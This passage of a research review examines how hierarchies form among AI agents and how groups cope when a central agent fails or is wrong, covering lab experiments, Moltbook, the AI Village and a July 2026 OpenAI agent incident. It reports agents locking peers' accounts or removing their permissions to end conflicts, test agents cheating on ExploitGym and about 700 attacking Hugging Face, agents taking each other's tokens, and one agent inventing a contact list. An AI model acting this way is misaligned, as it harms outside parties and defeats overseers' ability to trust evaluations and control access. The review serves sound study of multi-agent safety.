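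## Controlled experiments with AI agents

Hierarchies have formed in several experimental groups of AI agents, but they were usually shallow and often ended with the task. In other experiments, researchers put a faulty or stubborn agent at the centre of a group, where it did far more damage than at the edge. Very few experiments have let a hierarchy form and then removed the agent at the top. In the main experiment that did, the group recovered almost at once, but the tasks had given the removed agent little chance to become hard to replace.

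### Dependence among three box-pushing agents

Chen and colleagues trained their three agents by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Each agent has a policy π, a network that turns what it observes into an action. The dependence of agent i on agent j is the gradient

∇ᵢⱼ = ∂πᵢ / ∂Oⱼ,

where Oⱼ is what agent i observes about agent j. A large gradient means that a small change in j's position or speed changes i's action a lot. Each agent's net score is

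Dᵢ = Σ (|∇ⱼᵢ| − |∇ᵢⱼ|), summed over the other agents j.

Suppose agents 2 and 3 respond to agent 1 with strengths 5 and 4, while agent 1 responds to them with strengths 2 and 3. Then agent 1's score is D₁ = (5 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 4. The three agents' scores always add up to zero.

In one layout, the agents had to push the box between two obstacles to a target at the top left. Agent 1, which started directly behind the box, had the highest score while the group pushed straight ahead (steps 0 to 11 of 50). Agent 2 led while they steered through the gap and turned left (steps 12 to 37), and agent 1 led again on the final stretch. When the target was at the top right, agent 3 led during the turn instead. These changes of leader are called alternating dominance, as opposed to persistent dominance, in which one agent has the highest score from start to finish.

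The networks' random starting weights partly determined which pattern appeared. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with six sets of starting weights for each layout. In the top-left layout, agent 1 led throughout in three of the six cases, and the leader changed in the other three.

The finding that hierarchies always emerge is weaker than it looks, because the procedure counts a hierarchy whenever one agent's score exceeds another's, and scores that can take any value are almost never equal. The change of leader over time is more informative. But an agent's high score does not mean that the others need it. Collisions reduce the agents' reward, so they may be sensitive to a peer partly because they are avoiding it. Chen and colleagues did not remove any agent, so the experiment does not show whether the other two could have delivered the box without their leader.

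### Ranks among language-model agents

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, looked for hierarchies in groups of 4 to 256 language-model agents. The experiment covers about 25,000 task runs with eight models and eight protocols (rules for how agents divide the work), but Dochkina gives detailed results for only four protocols. The tasks range from a software security review to a dispute over resources between a company's chief executive, lawyers and finance chief.

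Dochkina measures hierarchy by depth, the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. Depth grew from 1 in groups of 4 to 2 in groups of 64, which Dochkina interprets as at most two layers of management. It was also greater on the hardest tasks (1.6) than on the simplest (1.2). But depth, like Mao and Tino's incoherence measure, does not show how many agents rely on the one at the top.

Few of these roles lasted. Agents that could choose their own roles invented new ones for each task, and groups of eight used 5,006 different role names in all. In separate experiments, agents built up skill profiles that determined which work they received. Their roles became stable, and more so in larger groups, but hierarchy depth stayed at 1 at every group size. Memory may therefore make passing roles last, as the Bonabeau model would suggest, without producing a chain of command.

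Copies of one model also seem to take on less distinct roles than a mixture of models. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put language models in a group chat to plan a project and told each only its own name and the others' names. Two AI judges coded every message for behaviour such as leading, agreeing or making technical proposals. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the average similarity between members was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of copies. El Kandoussi did not measure whether the others followed a model that behaved like a leader, so this behaviour is weak evidence of rank.

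Identical agents can nevertheless come to handle unequal amounts of work. In experiments with such agents, Venkatesh and Cui found that the busiest tenth did a larger share of the work when agents more strongly favoured claims that were already busy (correlation 0.97). Task success was highest at moderate levels of coordination, and 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed. Difficult tasks might cause both the intense coordination and the failures, so this does not prove that a dominant few made the groups worse.

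Assigning a leader does not guarantee a working hierarchy. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups were told only to form teams, others were given a list of team types, and others were told to take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from leadership. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the existing results on managers in agent teams as contradictory.

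The choice of model mattered much more than the chief executive. Groups running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This avoids conflicts but may create key-person risk, since nobody else has worked on a file if its owner disappears. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged most of their changes.

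Agents can also gain rank by taking access away from others. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others' accounts or removing their permissions. The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never settled. An agent that wins this way controls the work without having earned any deference. If it then fails, the others may be unable to continue because it holds the only remaining access.

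### How agents choose whom to rely on

Language models seem to choose popular partners, at least when popularity distinguishes the candidates. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) compares networks in which Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the links with networks grown by fixed rules. The model's networks had many highly connected members, especially when newcomers made five links and could choose from 50 candidates. They resembled networks in which newcomers always pick the best-connected candidates, a stronger bias than preferential attachment, where popularity only makes a candidate more likely to be chosen.

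*Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024) describes an earlier test in which models chose links among members of real social and company networks, each of whom had a profile. The models mainly chose members similar to themselves, and popularity had a smaller effect. The two studies' results may differ because the profiles gave the models something besides popularity to consider. If agents mostly link to similar agents, a group will tend to have several local hubs, and losing one should do less damage than losing a single central hub. However, both studies used models that are now old, and an agent may not need the contacts it prefers.

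Training can produce a much more extreme preference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes one-dominant-agent collapse, which can arise when developers train an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, and reward the whole team for the result. The orchestrator may come to send nearly all the work to one worker that is only slightly better than average. This resembles the urn model's runaway leader, except that the favourite here has a small advantage. The team should lose little if the favourite disappears, provided the orchestrator can switch to workers it has almost stopped using. The survey reports no general fix for the collapse.

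### Leaders chosen by vote

Elected leaders differ from informal ones in that everyone knows who leads and when the group can choose again. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 8 or 20 agents that harvest a shared resource for up to six cycles. The resource regrows from what they leave, but the simulation ends if they take too much. In some groups, candidates with different personalities proposed harvesting policies and the other agents voted at the start of each cycle. Other groups had a fixed leader or none.

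The results below are for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful. A "prosocial" leader tries to maximise the group's harvest, while a "competitive" one tries to beat the others.

| Leadership | Group's total harvest | Cycles survived (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Elected (average) | 179 | 4.5 |

Across the models, groups with elections harvested 55% more than groups without leaders and 17% more than groups with fixed leaders. But a fixed prosocial leader did better than elections in the table, so elections helped mainly because they usually kept bad candidates out. Competitive candidates often received no votes. Replacing a bad leader later would have been much less useful, since groups with a fixed competitive leader typically exhausted the resource in the first cycle.

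Faulkner and colleagues also mapped who mentioned whom in discussion and who invited whom to speak. No type of candidate was significantly more likely to sit on the paths between other agents, and the researchers conclude that the elected leader did not control the flow of information. But their test compares personality types, not the current leader with everyone else. The leader was also an information hub in one respect by design, because only the leader saw the true harvest figures and reported them to the group. An informal hub may have similar private knowledge, but the group has no scheduled election at which to reconsider the hub's position.

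### Removing an agent

In self-organising groups of 32 agents that could all communicate with one another, Dochkina removed the hub, removed a random agent, or switched a quarter of the agents to a different model. In all three cases, quality recovered within one iteration, which is probably one task.

This is the most direct evidence that such groups can cope with losing a hub, but the test was easy. Every agent could reach every other, so removing the hub cut nobody off. Each step also brought a new task, so the group hardly needed the hub's unfinished work. Dochkina does not report how far quality fell before it recovered, so a deep but brief drop would look the same as a small one. Losing the hub had the same reported effect as losing a random agent, which suggests either that the hub mattered little or that the measure was too coarse to show the difference.

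A pilot with eight agents, all running the small model GPT-4.1-mini, gives resilience scores for four protocols.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | 0.640 | 0.774 |
| Sequential (hybrid) | Agents choose in turn, after seeing the finished work of those before them | 0.724 | 0.829 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce their intentions, then choose | 0.510 | 0.580 |
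| Shared (fully autonomous) | Agents choose at the same time, seeing only roles from past tasks | 0.503 | 0.589 |

Dochkina gives no formula for the resilience score and does not explain the differences in it. The paper explains only differences in quality, which it attributes to a coordinator being a single point of failure and to fully autonomous agents duplicating one another's roles because they cannot see what the others are choosing. Duplication would ordinarily make a group more resilient, since a duplicated role survives the loss of one agent, yet the autonomous protocol scored far below the coordinator on resilience.

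What the agents can see may explain this. A coordinator can leave a missing worker out of its next plan, and agents working in turn can see which parts of the job nobody has done. Fully autonomous agents see only past roles, so each may assume that a missing agent is still doing its usual job. The score may instead mostly reflect quality, since the two columns rank the protocols almost identically. The coordinator's high score would also mean much less if only workers were lost, and Dochkina does not break the score down by which agent was lost.

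These scores also depend on an AI judge, a language model that rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practicality. Dochkina added up the ratings to measure quality. The judge may reward long or confident answers, and no human check has ruled this out. The hybrid protocol's higher quality is better established than its resilience. In later tests with 16 agents, its quality scores were 12% to 14% higher than the coordinator's with each of three stronger models.

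El Kandoussi's group chats included a natural test of how agents react to a missing peer. One member, a version of DeepSeek R1, was no longer in service, so every call to it returned a shutdown notice. The other agents reacted to its absence in only 6 of the 21 baseline runs, 13 times in total. They only noted the absence eight times, took over the missing agent's work twice and redistributed its tasks three times. El Kandoussi interprets this as some built-in fault tolerance, but the groups ignored the failure in most runs. The missing agent had also never worked, so the others had not come to depend on it, and the study did not measure whether its absence made the plans worse.

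*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) found that human groups were consistently more resilient than language-model agents in the same disrupted scenarios. Communication helped the agents at every level of disruption, although they still did badly in the most severe scenarios. Losing a hub that carries most of a group's messages could therefore do serious harm even if the hub does little of the work, because the group would also lose its means of adapting.

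### A wrong agent at the centre

Researchers have corrupted central agents more often than they have removed them. The 2026 survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* cites Huang and colleagues' 2024 study of malicious agents among the earlier evidence that a group's layout affects how far a fault spreads. In more recent experiments, researchers move the faulty agent between the centre and the edge and compare the damage.

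*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tests two common agent frameworks in which a manager communicates with several workers. When the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice with the manager, every agent came to rely on it. When they planted it with a worker, 10% of agents did so in one framework and 16% in the other. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) finds the same pattern in groups of six that include a misleading agent. Averaged over six families of models, the misleading agent succeeded 65% of the time at the centre of a star network, 33% in a group where everyone could communicate with everyone, and 24% at the edge of a star.

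*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups. Its 10,000 agents played a naming game, in which two agents at a time try to say the same word. After the group had settled on one word, the researchers made some agents always say a different one and measured how many of these agents it took to change the whole group's choice. In a network with strong hubs, the median was 3% of the group if these agents were the best connected, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were the least connected.

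The median of three per cent (2.6% before rounding) is still about 260 agents. The most connected class of agents, with 36 to 100 links each, made up 2.5% of this network, so changing the group's word typically required about as many agents as that whole class contained, and one wrong hub would rarely have been enough. The agents were also simpler than real ones. Passaro and colleagues extracted tables of probabilities from four older models and let each agent remember only its last five interactions, so an agent could not work out that a particular neighbour was stubborn and ignore it.

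All three experiments imposed the layout. A worker in an imposed star can consult only the manager, while an agent that is used to asking one peer could ask someone else. The results therefore show how much damage a hub that is wrong can do when the other agents have no alternative, which is probably an upper limit for most informal hubs.

Coordinators also cause many failures without sabotage. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) describes four systems in which GPT-4o assigned work to other agents. Human reviewers attributed 68% of the failures to the orchestrator, which sometimes lost track of the task and then repeated steps or stopped too early. This share is high partly because only the orchestrator makes plans, so every planning error counts against it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) likewise finds that differences between teams came mostly from the lead agent rather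 than the specialists. In larger teams, the lead was more likely to submit the result before hearing back from a specialist it had contacted.

*ResMAS* (2026) gave every agent the same chance of producing a random answer in each round and found that a hierarchical layout withstood these errors better than a centralised star layout. Because the test did not single out the agent at the top, it does not show what happens when that agent is the one that is wrong.

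A group can limit the damage if its members notice that a source is wrong. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts said, but nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the two Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

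The scouts followed scripts, so the test measures one agent's judgement, not the behaviour of a whole group. The listener could also compare reports, which followers of an informal hub may not be able to do. If the hub is the only agent that has read a file, no other report can contradict it, and even a very careful listener could miss a lie.

Agents can also trust the group too much and a well-informed individual too little. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent can therefore have information that the group needs without gaining influence. A map of who defers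 to whom would not show that agent's importance, and neither would a removal test if the group was already ignoring the agent's information.

### Replacing a faulty agent

Failover means passing a failed agent's work to a replacement. *PANDA* (2026) describes a failover procedure that needs no central coordinator. If an agent crashes, a teammate with the same capability takes over its tasks. If no teammate has it, the agent that noticed the crash searches its own list of known agents for a substitute, and broadcasts a request if it finds none.

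Failover can greatly improve accuracy when agents are faulty. *MA-Mesh* (2026) presents a system that monitors agents, lets them check each other's work and moves roles away from faulty ones. On web-development tasks, its accuracy was 60% normally and 50% when the researchers injected faults. Without failover, accuracy was 53% normally but only 4% with faults, so a test without faults would have shown only a small benefit from failover. With failover but no mutual checking, accuracy under faults was 18%, so reassigning roles was of limited use without a way to detect bad work.

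Agents that get worse without crashing are harder to replace because they keep answering. *MeshHeal* (2026) tests such failures in a group of six agents on reasoning, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Each task required two abilities, and the group had three agents for each. When some agents became persistently worse, the accuracy of AutoGen, a widely used framework, fell from 79% to 42%. MeshHeal, which detects weak agents and redirects their work, stayed at about 83%, but it used 51,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, more than three times AutoGen's 15,000. Spare agents seem to be of little use if the group keeps sending work to the weak ones.

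A faulty leader can delay the whole group, since the other agents usually wait for its proposal. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes existing systems that respond to a faulty leader by starting a new round under a different one. The group loses a round each time this happens, so an attacker who can target whichever agent leads next could keep slowing the group down.

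Replacing an agent also fails if the new one makes the same mistake. Anthropic's experiments include examples of copies making identical choices. When 30 agents started a game project at the same time, 18 created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. In one run, agents sharing a limited job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

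These agents began in nearly identical situations, and Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more. But a replacement hub will often inherit the old hub's notes and instructions, which makes their situations similar again. A fresh copy of the same model should therefore work well after a crash but poorly against mistakes the model tends to make. Switching to another model should help more with those mistakes, and Dochkina's groups tolerated a change of model in a quarter of their agents.

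### Short runs, small groups and older models

The experiments cover very different conditions, and most gave a hierarchy little time to form.

| Experiment | Group size | Length of a run | What happened to central agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 50 steps | No removal |
| Dochkina (removal test) | 32 | A series of separate tasks | The hub was missing after removal |
| Anthropic (game) | Up to 80 | 12 hours | No removal |
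| Faulkner and colleagues | 8 or 20 | Up to 6 cycles | Elections could replace the leader |
| El Kandoussi | 8 | About 11 messages each in most runs | One ordinary member never worked |
| Passaro and colleagues | 10,000 | Up to 100,000 rounds | Hubs promoted a different word |

Short runs probably make groups look less fragile than they would be in long projects, because a hub has little time to collect knowledge, credentials or contacts that no other agent has. Small groups could bias the results in either direction. Losing one agent out of six can matter a great deal, but six agents can also keep track of one another more easily than hundreds can.

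Much of the evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which is a bigger problem here than it would be in many fields. In Anthropic's tests, newer models were often far better at detecting lies, using private information and settling conflicts, so groups of them might notice a bad hub sooner. But better cooperation could also make agents more specialised and therefore harder to replace, so it would be unsafe to assume that fragility declines as models improve.

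Researchers could run an experiment on AI agents that nobody could run on a human organisation. They could let a group work for several days, save its complete state and restart it many times from that point. They would leave the group unchanged in some restarts, remove a random agent in others and remove the hub in the rest. Because every restart would share the same history, any consistent difference would come from the removal. In further restarts, they could replace the hub and give the new agent the old hub's notes, its credentials or both. This would show whether the group had depended on what the hub knew, what it could access or only the position it held.

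## Observations of AI agents in shared and open settings

Researchers have observed AI agents outside controlled experiments on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, and in the AI Village, where agents from several developers have worked together since April 2025. On Moltbook, a few accounts get much of the attention, but there is little evidence that the others depend on them. Agents in the AI Village sometimes rely on each other, but nobody has measured what the group loses when an agent leaves.

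### Unequal attention on Moltbook

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote, and votes add to an account's score, called karma. The agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes them at intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) draws on 40 days of data on about 120,000 accounts. It reports that each agent fetches an instruction file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it, checking the feed and sometimes posting or commenting.

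Most studies treat Moltbook as a network that links each commenter to the author it replied to. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers 6,159 accounts in the site's first 3.5 days. The average account replied to about 12 others, but the median account replied to only one, so a small number of accounts did most of the replying. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) followed 11,874 agents for 30 days and found that the top 1% accounted for 29% of engagement.

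Replies rarely went both ways. The share of links that were returned was 20% in Holtz's data, 13% in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), 3% in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, and 1% in the two weeks of data in Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). Different definitions may explain part of this spread, since Holtz counted replies to comments while Li counted only comments on posts. These studies cite shares of roughly 20% to 70% for human networks, so even the highest figure is at the bottom of the human range.

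A hierarchy in which many agents followed a few would also produce one-way links. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, so an agent that asked a popular author for help in the comments would rarely have received an answer.

### Whether the same accounts stayed central

In a study of Moltbook separate from Li's, Li and colleagues built a new network for each day and ranked accounts by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from prominent accounts. They called the accounts above the largest gap in each day's scores supernodes. There were fewer than ten on any day, and the accounts kept changing. When the researchers asked on the site who its influential users were, the agents did not agree on anyone and sometimes referred to accounts or posts that did not exist.

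Mukherjee and colleagues, whose data run to late February, instead report that hubs were forming at an accelerating rate. The two findings are compatible, because attention can become more concentrated while the accounts receiving it change. Pooling several weeks of data into one network can also make a brief burst of popularity look like a lasting position. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* ranks eudaemon_0 first. This account presented itself as a guide for other agents and received replies from 1,244 accounts. Its high rank on several measures makes it a plausible informal leader, but a pooled total cannot show how long it led.

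Few accounts stayed active long enough to lead for months. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of accounts that had posted or commented at least five times were inactive for at least the last two days of the 40-day collection. Some may have returned later, but a site with this much turnover constantly loses prominent accounts, and new posts keep appearing anyway.

### Simulated removals

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, deleted accounts from a map of 39,924 Moltbook users. They removed accounts at random, or started with those that had received comments from the most other users, or with those that had commented on the most others. The table shows the size of the largest remaining connected group as a share of its original size.

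| Accounts removed | Random | Most commented-on first | Widest commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

When 20% of accounts were removed at random, 78% of the original network stayed connected, close to the maximum possible 80%. Removing the 1% of accounts that commented most widely, about 400, cut off another 24% of the network, or roughly 9,500 accounts. The most popular accounts mattered much less to the network's connections than those that commented most widely.

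Sodano and colleagues conclude that the Moltbook network depends strongly on a small minority of accounts, which is true of its recorded links but probably not of the agents' ability to interact. Half the accounts had written no more than one comment, so many were probably connected only because a prolific commenter had once replied to them. Deleting that commenter removes the link, but the other account can still read the feed, post and comment. Agents can also find each other without a hub. In Li's data, 86% of first contacts between accounts came through new posts in the feed and under 1% through mentions.

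Moltbook has also actually lost some of its busiest accounts. Li identified four accounts, apparently under common control, that wrote 32% of the comments in an early part of the data, almost all of them on 5 February. Their share then fell to 0.5%, and new mass commenters partly replaced them. Li did not measure whether other accounts behaved differently afterwards. The four had mostly replied within minutes to posts with very few upvotes, so other agents probably did not depend on their comments.

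### Popularity without influence

A high karma score on Moltbook is poor evidence even of popularity. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had published only four posts. Across the site, karma had almost no correlation with how active an account was (0.05) or how many followers it had (0.001), and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts did not earn their scores by taking part. Karma was nevertheless the best predictor of whether a post got any response. Since the feed ranks posts by score, early votes may make a post more visible and so bring it more votes, a process similar to preferential attachment.

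*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) treats the best-connected accounts as opinion leaders who drive the spread of information and trends, but it infers this from their position in the network. A more direct test by Li and colleagues suggests otherwise. They compared agents' posts from before and after they commented on another post. On average, the agents' later posts were no closer in meaning to the one they commented on than their earlier posts were. Agents also did not shift towards the kinds of post that had won them the most votes. These tests are strong evidence that ordinary commenting did not change what agents wrote, though they would not detect an agent that read a useful tip and applied it in private work for its owner.

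Influence may be slower or more local than those tests could detect. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) used nearly five months of data from 181,585 agents and analysed the 30,076 that posted regularly. Over the weeks, the agents' output became slightly more similar to one another's. In communities with more unusually original agents, the other agents' output was also more varied. These agents may have influenced their neighbours, but an interesting topic could equally have attracted the unusually original agents and produced the variety.

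Agents on Moltbook depend most clearly on the site itself. A redesign and an outage each affected activity there more than any single agent's departure could have. The daily number of posts halved after the operators redesigned the site's instruction file in March. When a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours, every account lost access and needed new credentials afterwards.

### The owners behind the accounts

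Some of the behaviour on Moltbook comes from people. Owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some leave it much more freedom than others (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that owners of agents with more varied output tended to supply broad material and revise it when the agent became repetitive. If such an agent became a hub, its value to others might depend on its owner's effort, which a fresh copy of the same model would not replace.

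Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish human steering from automatic behaviour. An agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals irregular. By this measure, 15% of the accounts with enough posts looked autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts, even though many of these acted several times a minute, which suggests they were running scripts. Li also contradicts himself on which accounts returned first after the shutdown, the event he uses to validate the method. Human steering was probably common, but the percentages are unreliable.

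Independent agents are also hard to count because one owner can run many of them. Li cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time. Several hubs with the same owner could disappear on the same day, and a network of accounts would not show this risk of common-cause failure in advance.

### A hobbyist's trial with five agents

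Moltbook gives agents little reason to need each other, so small groups that share a resource might be more informative. A hobbyist who writes as snats ran one such trial after reading OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident. *The agents, they just want to talk* describes five GPT-5.6 agents with a shared folder and the goal of lasting as long as possible on a limited budget of output tokens. Each started with 5,000 tokens and could draw more from a common pool. The agents first raced to claim the pool, then began leaving each other notes and trying to cooperate.

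In a second run, the agents had to sign their messages in a single shared file. They discovered that they could take tokens from one another by name, and some publicly planned to rob the rest. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another. The signed names may not explain the conflict, because snats had also cut the starting budget to 2,000 tokens, and scarcity alone might have caused it. The account describes only a few sessions and does not measure the agents' ranks. An agent that has taken its peers' tokens is richer than they are, but they do not rely on it and would probably be better off if it disappeared before taking more.

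### Dependence in the AI Village

The AI Village comes closer to a workplace. Its agents have their own computers and memory files, share a group chat and documents, and pursue a common goal for weeks at a time. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich observed the project as it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. The organisers at AI Digest publish a timeline of goals, arrivals and departures, but a language model wrote its summaries, so their details may be wrong.

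The agents came to rely on particular peers mostly through practical accidents. In August 2025, they built a form for collecting environmental data, but only OpenAI's o3 could open it. The group lost two days trying to share a working link until a human found the right address. The other agents had depended on o3 for access, though it was neither better at the work nor trying to lead. In October, when each agent had to build a website, Grok 4 spent days stuck on its computer's interface, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually built and published the site for it. Neither episode suggests a lasting rank, but counting chat messages would probably not have revealed either dependency.

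Leadership was even less stable. During one break in June 2025, the agents set up rotating leadership, which should limit the disruption from losing any one leader. The organisers later introduced their own ranking. According to the AI Village blog, they usually split the chat into two rooms, #best and #rest, and put the most generally capable models in #best. After that, any deference to those models could reflect the organisers' labels as well as the agents' own experience.

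### Departures and handover notes

Seven agents left the Village between April and October 2025. Three of the original four left during the first goal, a charity fundraiser, and newer models replaced them within the same two weeks. The campaign continued and raised $1,984. The group could evidently survive heavy turnover, but nobody knows how much it would have raised without the changes.

The departure of Claude Opus 4 better shows how hard these events are to interpret. It had made the most profit in a contest between online shops and had completed more than 50 of the tests the agents designed for themselves. It left on 8 September, the day the group began planning an experiment on human volunteers. The agents recruited only 39 of the 126 people they needed, then realised they had never put the experimental conditions in place. Opus 4's absence may have contributed to these failures, but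 the group had made similar mistakes while it was present, and its close successor, Claude Opus 4.1, had already been there for three weeks. Opus 4's best results had also come from solo work, so it may never have been a hub.

Agents could also exclude a peer for the wrong reason. In a game where some players were secret saboteurs, the other agents voted out Claude Code after it had a technical fault. An organiser explained the fault the next day, but the agents let their vote stand. A group that mistakes a technical fault for misconduct may exclude a member it needs, although the rules of this game encouraged suspicion.

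Kozobarich reports that agents in the Village wrote many handover notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but rarely returned to them. They did not direct newcomers to the guides, and they rediscovered lessons they had already written down. The agents can also query a tool that searches the Village's past conversations, but this has not solved the problem. Written records should make departures less disruptive, but if a hub left, much of what it knew might remain in writing and go unused.

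The notes that agents did use could preserve mistakes. After a fixed number of actions, each agent summarises its recent work for its memory file, and Kozobarich found that these summaries tended to keep conclusions but lose the doubts about them. AI Digest describes a list of 93 contacts that the agents believed they had compiled for an event. One agent had probably invented the list, and the others had copied the claim into their own memories. They spent hours searching for the file even after several people told them that it had never existed. Removing the agent that invented the list would not have helped by then, because the mistake was already in the others' memories.

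## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found each other through a shared message board. Within five days they had coordinators, owners of shared files and rules for stopping one another's work. The leading agent changed several times while the work continued. On 12 July, all the main coordinators of the group's largest project stopped and activity fell. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time, so the drop does not show that the group depended on its leaders. The board outlasted most of its users, and agents that arrived later adopted the customs of earlier users.

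### The agents and the evidence

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. The agents that found the message board used it to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues count over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences in rank arose mostly among copies of one model.

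Wijk and colleagues, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and the records of about 1,300 agents. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose record they had. Many records have short gaps, however, and the investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The analysis of the records is less reliable than the records themselves. Most of the records were too long for a person to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did the bulk of the reading and produced over a thousand pages of findings. Wijk and colleagues report that these copies made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) also criticises the analysis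 as rushed. This matters for a study of hierarchy because a reader that expects organisation can mistake a few bossy messages for a chain of command. Individual messages are the firmest evidence here, and deserve more trust than labels such as "coordinator" or any percentage based on an AI's sorting of messages.

### A founder hands over its work

The main board began late on 8 July, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, decided that the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder did not understand what it had started and supposed that the others had all discovered messaging at the same time. It also did not know that another board, about five hours older, was already in use. The older board never became as popular, so being first did not determine which channel the group would use.

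About ten hours after the founding, a second agent with exactly the same task introduced itself. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the second part of its name. It told the founder that it had a much larger remaining budget, enough to do far more work before its run ended, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that PHASEONE[big] could take over the research, and posted its own findings and unfinished projects as a compressed file.

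The newcomer used the notes at once. It saw that its predecessor had already examined one piece of software, so it decided not to examine it again. In the AI Village, by contrast, agents wrote many handover notes and seldom read them. The difference may be that PHASEONE[big] had asked for these notes and was about to start the task they covered. This succession was also easier than one after a crash, because the founder was still running and could answer questions.

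Leech and Fraser describe the group as having "a hierarchy based on merit". This is doubtful for PHASEONE[big], which ran on the same kind of model as most of its peers. Its budget set it apart when it arrived, and soon afterwards so did the founder's notes. Agents often stated their remaining budgets in messages, so others could see which peers would be around for long. A large budget is a sensible reason to give an agent a long project, but it isn't evidence of good judgement. OpenAI redacted the budget sizes, so outsiders cannot check whether the agents with the largest remaining budgets generally became the coordinators.

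### How far the others followed PHASEONE[big]

PHASEONE[big] decided early that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself, and complained that too many agents were duplicating one another's work. By 13:00 UTC on 9 July, less than five hours after it introduced itself, it had sent 31 assignments, and it eventually sent hundreds. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% across all its active periods. They call these estimates uncertain because the figures come from comparing two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment.

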